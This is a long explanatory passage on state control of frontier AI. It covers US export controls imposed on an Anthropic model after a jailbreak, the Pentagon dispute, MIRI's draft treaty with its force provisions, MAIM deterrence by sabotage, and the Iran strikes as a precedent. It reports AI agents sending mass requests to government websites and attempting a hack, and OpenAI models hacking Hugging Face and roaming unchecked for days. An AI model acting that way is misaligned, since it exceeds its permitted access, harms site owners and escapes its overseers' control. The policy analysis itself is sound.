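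According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Department might answer that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy the model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies, a technique known as distillation. The essay presents this argument as weak because the deemed-export rule expressly leaves out the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

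Rozenshtein, a law professor, offered the Department a better argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer could be an export if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. Controlling only the weights would have been legally safest, but it would not have covered ordinary users, and it would have barred foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have been needed to fix the fault. Rozenshtein judged the legal framework "facially plausible". Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Department a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using those grounds against every foreigner.

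A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the Department withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had obeyed long before any court could decide whether it had to. This is normal under a monopoly on violence, because defying a valid order usually has far worse consequences than obeying an invalid one.

The order also cut off users in countries where American police have no authority, such as Canada and Japan. Lutnick did not need those countries' permission, because the company that served the users was in the United States. As long as a few American companies run the best models and keep the weights to themselves, the US government can switch those models off for the whole world. Foreign users had no vote on the order and no warning of it, and Axios reported that losing access weakened allies' cyber defences.

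### The complaint that the order was arbitrary

By Yudkowsky's standard, the order was avoidable, because Anthropic escaped punishment by obeying. But it was hardly predictable, because no published rule specified what kind of jailbreak would lead to a recall. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Just Security complained that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon was the cause. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order.

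At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that it was based on a telephone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

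The administration defends the controls by saying it had run out of other options. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the claim that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why only one company got a letter.

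Whether the danger justified the haste depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and most of the evidence on that comes from Anthropic. The company tested eight other models, including small and old ones, and found that all of them could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ordinarily ask. In mid-June the government had published neither its order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not check its side. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed very little danger. But officials did not have those tests on the night of 12 June, and a months-long public consultation would have been useless in a real emergency.

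The stronger criticism is that the government had no general rule ready. Anthropic itself asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and Rozenshtein wants Congress to create one. Kessler preferred to keep his discretion. The president's executive order of 2 June had directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". The scheme is not very voluntary if refusing to take part may bring a letter like Lutnick's. One person familiar with the events told Axios that it was already "a de-facto licensing regime".

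### The Pentagon dispute

The earlier dispute was over what the state could do with AI. The facts are in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin's court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

The US military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

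On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military.

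The courts have split over the designations. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one of them, MeriTalk reports. It found that the harm of having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict outweighed possible financial harm to one company. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. It held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the separate designation, made under a different rule, by two votes to one, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

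Anthropic could fight its own government and partly win because the country's courts can overrule its officials. But the California ruling came six months after the penalties began, and a smaller company might not have survived that long.

### Private AI as a rival to the state

Some commentators thought the Pentagon's demand was right in principle, even if it had behaved badly. Smith (2026) argues in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that a state needs a monopoly on violence, because it can't make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it. This is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Leaders of AI companies, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so a company that demands full control of it is asking for something no state would allow. If one company alone controlled a superintelligence, it would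 rule the world, and its chief executive would be "Emperor of Earth" whether or not he wanted the title. In Bostrom's terms, the company would be a singleton.

Smith builds on Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*. Thompson's argument is partly about democracy, since voters elect the president but not Amodei. He also thinks the government will almost inevitably destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position, because no state will tolerate an independent power that might rival its army. He concedes that current models are nowhere near that strong.

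The general claim seems right, and nearly follows from Weber's definition. If a company could defeat the army, the state's claim to a monopoly on force would have failed. It is much less clear that the claim settles Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic was refusing to sell a product for two purposes, and a missile maker that declines to build one kind of missile does not threaten the army. The California court also found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions.

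A model trained to refuse certain orders would be different, because the company's choices would then be built into the weapon. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on this possibility in the Washington ruling, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security work. The California court saw no basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and the government conceded there that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. As states hand more of their work to AI, this disagreement will probably matter more than the wording of contracts.

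Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes at length, made the opposing case. He agreed that private firms probably should not set military policy through contract terms, but thought the government should have cancelled the contract and explained why. In his view, by threatening the company's existence, the government told every investor in America to do business on its terms or lose the business. He saw this as an attack on private property and a sign of the republic's decline. One of Smith's readers added that a future Democratic administration could use the same label against SpaceX, Palantir or Anduril, technology companies that work with the military.

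Ball objects to the means, and Smith could accept most of that objection. A law requiring every developer above a certain capability to hold a licence would keep dangerous AI under public authority without letting a minister ruin a critic. Even with such a law, a state strong enough to take a weapon away from a company would also be strong enough to override the company's refusal to help with mass surveillance. Anthropic's two restrictions covered tools that officials would want if they turned the state's AI against the constitution.

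Smith also argues that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, may soon let an angry teenager do more damage than a tank could, yet governments control tanks far more strictly. He expects regulation to come only after an attack. To maintain its monopoly on violence in this case, a state would have to work out which of millions of users to stop.

### Force without knowledge

A state with a monopoly on violence still has to find out what is happening before it can act. On 17 June, five days after Lutnick's letter, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a website of the US Department of Education. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the episode for the research laboratory Transluce in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. The agents were apparently trying to answer a test question about school counsellors and racial harassment in four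 southern states. They also made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack the site. Over 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and the agents appear to have come from OpenAI. Related activity involved websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and several states.

On 25 September, the researchers told the Education Department about the attempted hack by AI agents, 100 days after it happened. They had worked it out from public sources, including a Portuguese web archive. They found no case in which agents obtained anything that was not already public, and the Department reported no effect on its website or databases. The Transluce report does not establish whether the Department's staff noticed the traffic at the time. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau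 data in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company discovered this in its own internal review. Most of what the public knows came from a company and a group of outside researchers, neither of which has any power of arrest.

In an earlier and more serious incident, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and moved around the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu, a member of Congress, wants shutdown powers for such cases, which would help once someone raised the alarm. On 12 June the government went from ultimatum to shutdown in about nine hours, but acting that fast helps much less if an AI has already been loose for days.

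States can close some of this gap by making disclosure a condition of a licence, sending inspectors, and punishing companies that hide incidents. Anthropic's promises in June included early access for government testers and quick reports of jailbreaks. Officials still need enough expertise to understand what they receive, and they cannot demand a report on something the company has not noticed.

### Models published abroad

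Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic kept the weights of its models on its own servers. Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, anyone can download and run a copy, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model. If the developer is foreign, an American letter does not bind it. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

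The June shutdown showed the limits of American authority. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers and write the same exploit demonstration. The order therefore kept Fable from American defenders while a Chinese model offered the ability that had caused the alarm. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that, as the ban ended, a Chinese model had just matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests.

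The order may still have been useful. The comparison covers only the fairly routine behaviour in Amazon's report, and Anthropic says that Mythos is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. As long as that was true, a government that controlled Mythos controlled a capability that attackers could not get elsewhere. It would lose that advantage if a foreign developer published an equally capable model.

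The United States could then forbid cloud companies on its territory from hosting the model, and it could prosecute people who used the model for crimes. It would also have to look for private copies on ordinary machines, which raises the problem of preventive policing again. Only the developer's own government could have stopped publication with a letter, and only before the weights came out.

A state can extend its reach somewhat by restricting exports that foreign developers need. When politicians asked Yudkowsky about their proposed national ban on new data centres, he answered that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. Such a ban could slow the training of the next foreign model if those countries could not make enough chips or buy them elsewhere, but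 it would do nothing about weights that people have already downloaded.

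## Acting across borders without a common government

A government that cannot persuade another country to shut down a data centre can only use pressure, sabotage or war. International law permits sabotage and war in very few circumstances.

### Who may authorise force

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids member states to threaten or use force against one another. The two main exceptions are self-defence and force that the Security Council authorises.

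The UN Security Council may impose sanctions or approve military action once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. The Council decides what counts as a threat to the peace, so it could include an AI training run. In 2004 the Council ordered every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, so it could probably issue a similar order about AI chips without claiming a new power.

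Someone would still have to enforce the Security Council's order. Under the UN Charter, members were supposed to provide troops to the Council, but no state has ever signed the necessary agreement. In practice, the Council authorizes willing states to use force, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

An enforcement decision by the UN Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A permanent member can veto measures against itself. In 1946 the United States proposed removing that power for breaches of atomic controls, in the Baruch Plan, but the proposal failed. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, can therefore each block action against themselves. The Council could act only against a country without a veto, and only if no permanent member protected it.

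In September 2026, for example, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its nuclear obligations. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto any sanctions.

Diplomats once found a way round the veto, in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Security Council's old sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result as invalid, which limited its effect. An AI treaty could copy the procedure, but the permanent members would have to accept it in advance, and it would not force any of them to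 apply the sanctions.

The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers an attack that has not yet begun. The traditional test, which comes from a border incident between Britain and the United States in 1837, requires a danger so immediate that it leaves no time to deliberate. A training run that might produce a dangerous AI next year does not meet that test. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

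Supporters of a strike on a data centre could answer that nobody can wait for a superintelligence to attack, because by then resistance would be useless. That is a serious argument for changing the rule, but the changed rule would also let any government attack a neighbour based on a forecast.

### Why punishing a state tends to become war

When a court fines a company, it doesn't punish the neighbours, and the company has no army to resist with. Sanctions on a state hurt millions of people who had no part in the offence, and an air strike hits territory defended by an army. In 1787, James Madison warned the convention that wrote the American constitution that force against a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment, and that the state would probably consider itself released from its earlier agreements.

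The risk of war also makes governments reluctant to respond to a breach at all. Suppose a government believes that a foreign AI project has a chance q of causing a disaster with cost L, and that attacking it has a chance w of starting a war with cost D. If the attack would certainly work and had no other costs, it would be worthwhile when

q × L > w × D.

If an attack carries a 10 per cent chance of war, and the war would be half as bad as the disaster, the government should attack only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 5 per cent. If the target is weak and the war would be only a hundredth as bad as the disaster, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. Force is therefore a more credible threat against weak states than against strong ones, although strong states have the most advanced AI. Governments also disagree widely about the chance of disaster, and no court can settle the question.

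### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for dealing with these problems by treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They would be the first members of the Executive Council governing the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

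MIRI's team thinks an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and impose sanctions on those that still refused.

The agreement prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies have already trained models at a scale the agreement would ban.

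Inspectors would check compliance with these limits by tracking AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. The coalition would track new chips as they left the factory. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check remotely what a chip is doing.

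The limit of 16 chips would make a secret run of the prohibited size very slow, but smaller illegal runs would remain possible on an unmonitored cluster. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assuming they ran at half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to complete a run of the prohibited size, but only about two weeks to pass the lower threshold.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. The draft uses an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without anyone's approval. This is why the draft also restricts research. By the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check on them through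 interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Watching them would be much less intrusive than watching whole populations, but the restrictions would make some kinds of science illegal.

The draft lets the United States and China use their own intelligence services to verify each other's compliance, since neither would trust an agency alone. But disputes between them would still be hard to settle. As long as they were the only two members of the Executive Council, no vote could go against either country without its consent. Each would judge its own case, like people in Hobbes's account of life without a common power.

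### Article XII: force by permission

The coalition's last resort is force. *Article XII*, in the version of the treaty on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the rules for what it calls "Protective Actions".

Any party may decide to act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. It may also act against countries that never joined. The article does not require a vote beforehand. The acting party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but it may skip these in an emergency or when time is short.

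The permitted measures include cyberattacks on AI development, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware or facilities. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting party must limit harm to civilians wherever practical. It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory, change a regime or pursue wider military aims.

When it acts, or as soon as security permits, the party must publish a statement that explains the purpose, identifies the activities and assets it is targeting, gives the conditions for stopping, and promises to stop once they are met. Force must then end without delay when any one of three things happens:

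- The treaty's inspection agency certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped.
- Someone verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed the chips or other assets.
- The acting party itself concludes that the threat has abated and informs the agency.

Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements or treat it as aggression. Afterwards, the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the treaty allows further steps against the party that acted.

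Inside a state, officials normally need legal authority before they raid a building. Article XII lets a government strike on its own judgment and explain itself later, because a council member could block a vote, or the vote could take longer than the training run. But the review afterwards is weak against the parties most likely to use the article. If the United States bombed a data centre in a third country, it would sit on the body that judged the attack.

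The article relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and extends it to pre-emptive action. A treaty cannot make that extension by itself, because the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties and a treaty does not take rights away from states that have not signed it. China and the United States could promise not to retaliate against each other, but a country outside the agreement would keep its full right to defend itself.

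The promise could still be useful between the two great powers. When one of them strikes a third country, one of the main dangers is that the other will misread the attack or defend the target. If Beijing and Washington had agreed in advance on what they would destroy and why, w in the inequality above would be lower.

### North Korea and the spread of the bomb

Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to a nuclear state in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He imagines that North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says diplomats should tell North Korea that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because the country would not survive the consequences, and he would accept the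 risk that it might.

Yudkowsky wants governments to state the threat in very plain words. On one view of the origins of the Second World War, Hitler personally read British warnings about Poland and mistook their diplomatic politeness for weakness. Yudkowsky also cites Saddam Hussein, who is thought to have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait.

Clear wording would help only if North Korea believed it. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is likely and would kill everyone, so in his view even a nuclear war could be worth risking. A president who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand would reach the opposite conclusion, and North Korea would have to guess which view the president held.

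The history of North Korea's own bomb is discouraging. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon but chose to negotiate, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul, the South Korean capital. It made that choice even though attacking North Korea was much less dangerous then than it would be now. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. In Yudkowsky's favour, no American president thought that a North Korean bomb would kill everyone on Earth.

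Yudkowsky also uses the history of nuclear weapons to answer the objection that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce a ban on superintelligence. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could keep the bomb from spreading to every country. He points out that states greatly slowed its spread "for some decades, at least" without one, and that ordinary people did not have to obey the IAEA in their daily lives.

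This is right as a claim about slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had made, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

But ten countries have built nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested one by 1964. Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea came later, and the average interval between new nuclear states lengthened from about four years to about twelve. If breaches of a ban on superintelligence occurred at random at the slower rate, the ban would have only about a one in five chance of lasting 20 years without one, and MIRI's draft may need to last for decades. The comparison is crude, since illegal AI projects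 might be easier or harder to stop than nuclear ones. Still, a record good enough for nuclear weapons could be far too poor for superintelligence, because the world has survived every new nuclear state so far but, by Yudkowsky's own account, would not survive one successful project to build a superintelligence.

Several of these countries succeeded because the states best able to stop them wanted something else from them. In the 1980s the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan, despite knowing about its nuclear programme, because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. China has protected North Korea from the pressure that might have brought down its government. The same conflicts of interest would hinder an AI treaty unless fear of AI outweighed them.

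The nuclear bargain was also easier for the great powers to accept than a ban on superintelligence would be. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it while denying it to others. A ban on superintelligence would bind the United States and China first, because they are closest to building it. The nuclear record shows that strong states can restrain weaker ones without tyranny, but it offers much less evidence about whether strong states will accept limits on themselves.

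### Deterrence by sabotage

Without a treaty, states might restrain one another by threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being hit by one in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

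The rivals would have two reasons to do so. The project might succeed and put them at its owner's mercy, or its owner might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, whether or not those powers have noticed. They dismiss voluntary pauses because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, and they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

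The proposed ladder of escalation starts with spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers corrupt a model's weights or training data, or make its chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants come after that, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. At the top, states attack many data centres at once or threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hope better cyberattacks will make physical strikes unnecessary. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

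They believe attackers have a large advantage. Nobody can currently protect a surface data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it before it was finished.

All this depends on seeing what a rival is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic, writing that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a state would also have to judge how close a project was to giving its owner dominance, when even its developers might not know. It would act too late if it underestimated the progress, and an overestimate would lead it to attack a data centre that was only running chatbots.

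Under MAIM, a state must attack a rival that has attacked nobody, on the basis of an intelligence estimate, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable explosion. Jason Ross Arnold raised the visibility problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan needs changes, such as clearer red lines, before it could deter anyone. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the plan in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), partly by arguing, as its title suggests, that the alternatives are worse.

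That comparison has some force, because if the United States and China will not sign a treaty, the alternative to a race with some fear of sabotage may be a race with none. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site was building a dangerous model, so that the inspected state could keep its secrets.

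Another difficulty is that secrecy makes the lower steps of the ladder safer but less useful as threats. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But an attack that looks like a software fault deters nobody, because the victim does not know it has been warned. And once every state expects sabotage, a real software fault may look like an attack.

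Article XII would permit much the same measures as MAIM, including cyberattacks and strikes. It mainly adds a public explanation, conditions for stopping and a later review. MAIM has no rule about when sabotage must end and leaves each state to decide whether its rival has done enough.

### What happened after the strikes on Iran

Since 2025 the United States and Israel have used force against Iran's nuclear programme, which they considered too dangerous to leave alone. The case tests several assumptions behind both Article XII and MAIM, although nuclear sites differ from data centres.

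Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Security Council had not authorised the attacks. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and struck an American air base in Qatar. The war lasted 12 days and, by each government's own count, killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and 33 in Israel.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating. American officials said this set Iran's nuclear program back about two years, while a leaked American intelligence assessment estimated a few months.

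The attackers and everyone else then lost track of the uranium. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched stock, some of which was close to weapons grade, was 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency has concluded it cannot establish the stock's current size, composition or location.

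Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. Murphy reports that in the quarter before the IAEA board met on 19 November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The United States and its European allies accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspection. Iran answered that nobody could expect normal inspections while attacks continued, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) from PressTV, an Iranian state outlet. Whatever Iran's other motives, a government that lets inspectors record its remaining sites may help future attackers find them. Iran has treated its old obligations as suspended while under attack, which fits Madison's prediction well.

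The conflict also grew. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Nuclear facilities were attacked again during that war. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and waived American sanctions without permanently ending them. The talks then stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that, as of 7 December, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

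Iran had by then been through every stage of the MAIM ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues use Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, as their model of covert sabotage. It slowed the programme but did not stop it, and open strikes and a wider war eventually followed. Years of sabotage and threats did not deter Iran from enriching uranium close to weapons grade, though they may have helped discourage it from building a bomb. The war of 2026 had causes besides the nuclear programme, and nobody can say how much the first strikes contributed to it.

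Two of Article XII's three conditions for ending force could not have been met here, because the attack had driven the inspectors out. The agency could not certify that the activity had stopped, and nobody could verify that the uranium was gone. Only the attacker could have decided to end the action. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring inspectors to return as part of any ceasefire, but someone would have to make the target comply.

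The weights of a trained AI model could be much easier to hide than uranium, since they fit on storage that one person could carry. Force would be more effective before training finished. MIRI and Hendrycks both want to act then, but the evidence of danger is also weakest at that point.

### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

Neither the treaty nor a managed form of deterrence has the support of both leading AI powers. On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

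Other sources list fewer supporting countries than Aguirre's 22. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The list on the Finnish president's website has 22 names, including two from Finland and the Commission's president, so it covers 20 countries. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None of the Security Council's five permanent members is on the list.

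The call does not propose banning superintelligence or using force against anyone. An institution that can convene states would still need them to agree on what to do. MIRI wants much more, although it also suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding stricter limits later.

Two days after the call, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told members that the danger was one "none can contain alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The permanent members responded very differently.

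According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or constraining it with a new global structure. He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the tech companies that the world could not leave the matter to them, and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation.

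China's position is harder to classify. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance, which sounds closer to MIRI's proposal than the American position does. But its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, warned against exclusive technological blocs and "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. A treaty that tracked chips and restricted research would limit that freedom. China might accept limits on the largest training runs while continuing to publish smaller models, but Fu did not offer this compromise to the Council.

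## What a world government would add, and what it would still have to fight

Treaties, sanctions and sabotage pressure a government to stop its own engineers. A world government could deal with the engineers directly. This is the best argument for having one, and Alexander Hamilton made the same argument in 1787 for a union of the thirteen American states.

### Law that reaches persons

Before the American constitution took effect, Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers but could not tax or arrest anyone, and the states often ignored it. In Federalist No. 15, a newspaper essay urging New York to ratify the constitution, Hamilton blamed this weakness on making laws for states instead of individuals. He argued that a law without a penalty is only advice, and that a penalty has to come from either the courts or an army. Courts can punish individuals, but punishing a state takes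 an army, so a union that makes laws for states must either be ignored or go to war.

In the sixteenth essay, Hamilton thought the first such war would probably end the union. Several states would probably have broken the rules at once, so they would join together in self-defence. A large state could win over its neighbours or bring in a foreign power.

He saw another advantage in laws that apply to individuals. If a union relies on its member states to carry out its laws, a state can defeat a law by doing nothing, or by promising to act and then delaying. If the union sends its own officers, the state has to obstruct them openly, and it needs its judges and citizens to go along.

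Suppose a company is training an illegal AI model in a rented data centre. Under a treaty, inspectors report the breach, other governments complain, and the host government announces an inquiry that may last longer than the training run. Under a world government, an inspector takes the evidence to a judge, who issues warrants for the building and the company's directors. Police then cut the power, seize the chips and make arrests. If the inspector was wrong, the company can appeal and get its machines back. Because the police can act directly against the company, nobody has to impose sanctions on the rest of the country or launch missiles at it.

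This would also make cheating much less attractive. In the earlier example, where governments seldom responded to a breach, the penalty had to exceed about four and a half times the gain to deter cheating. If police responded to 90 per cent of the breaches that inspectors found, a penalty of about a quarter of the gain would be enough.

Early debates about policing the atomic bomb involved the same distinction. In November 1945 Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, proposed that the UN have its own air force with 25 atomic bombs, paid for by a tax on international travel. The chemist Harold Urey, who had helped develop the bomb, wanted a UN commission to enforce a complete ban instead. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) recounts Urey's warning that if the United States made bombs illegally and a UN force destroyed the factories with atomic weapons, the attack would kill many innocent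 people and unite the country against the UN. He told the Senate he would rather face police officers with sidearms, who could arrest him, than have UN planes threaten his whole city.

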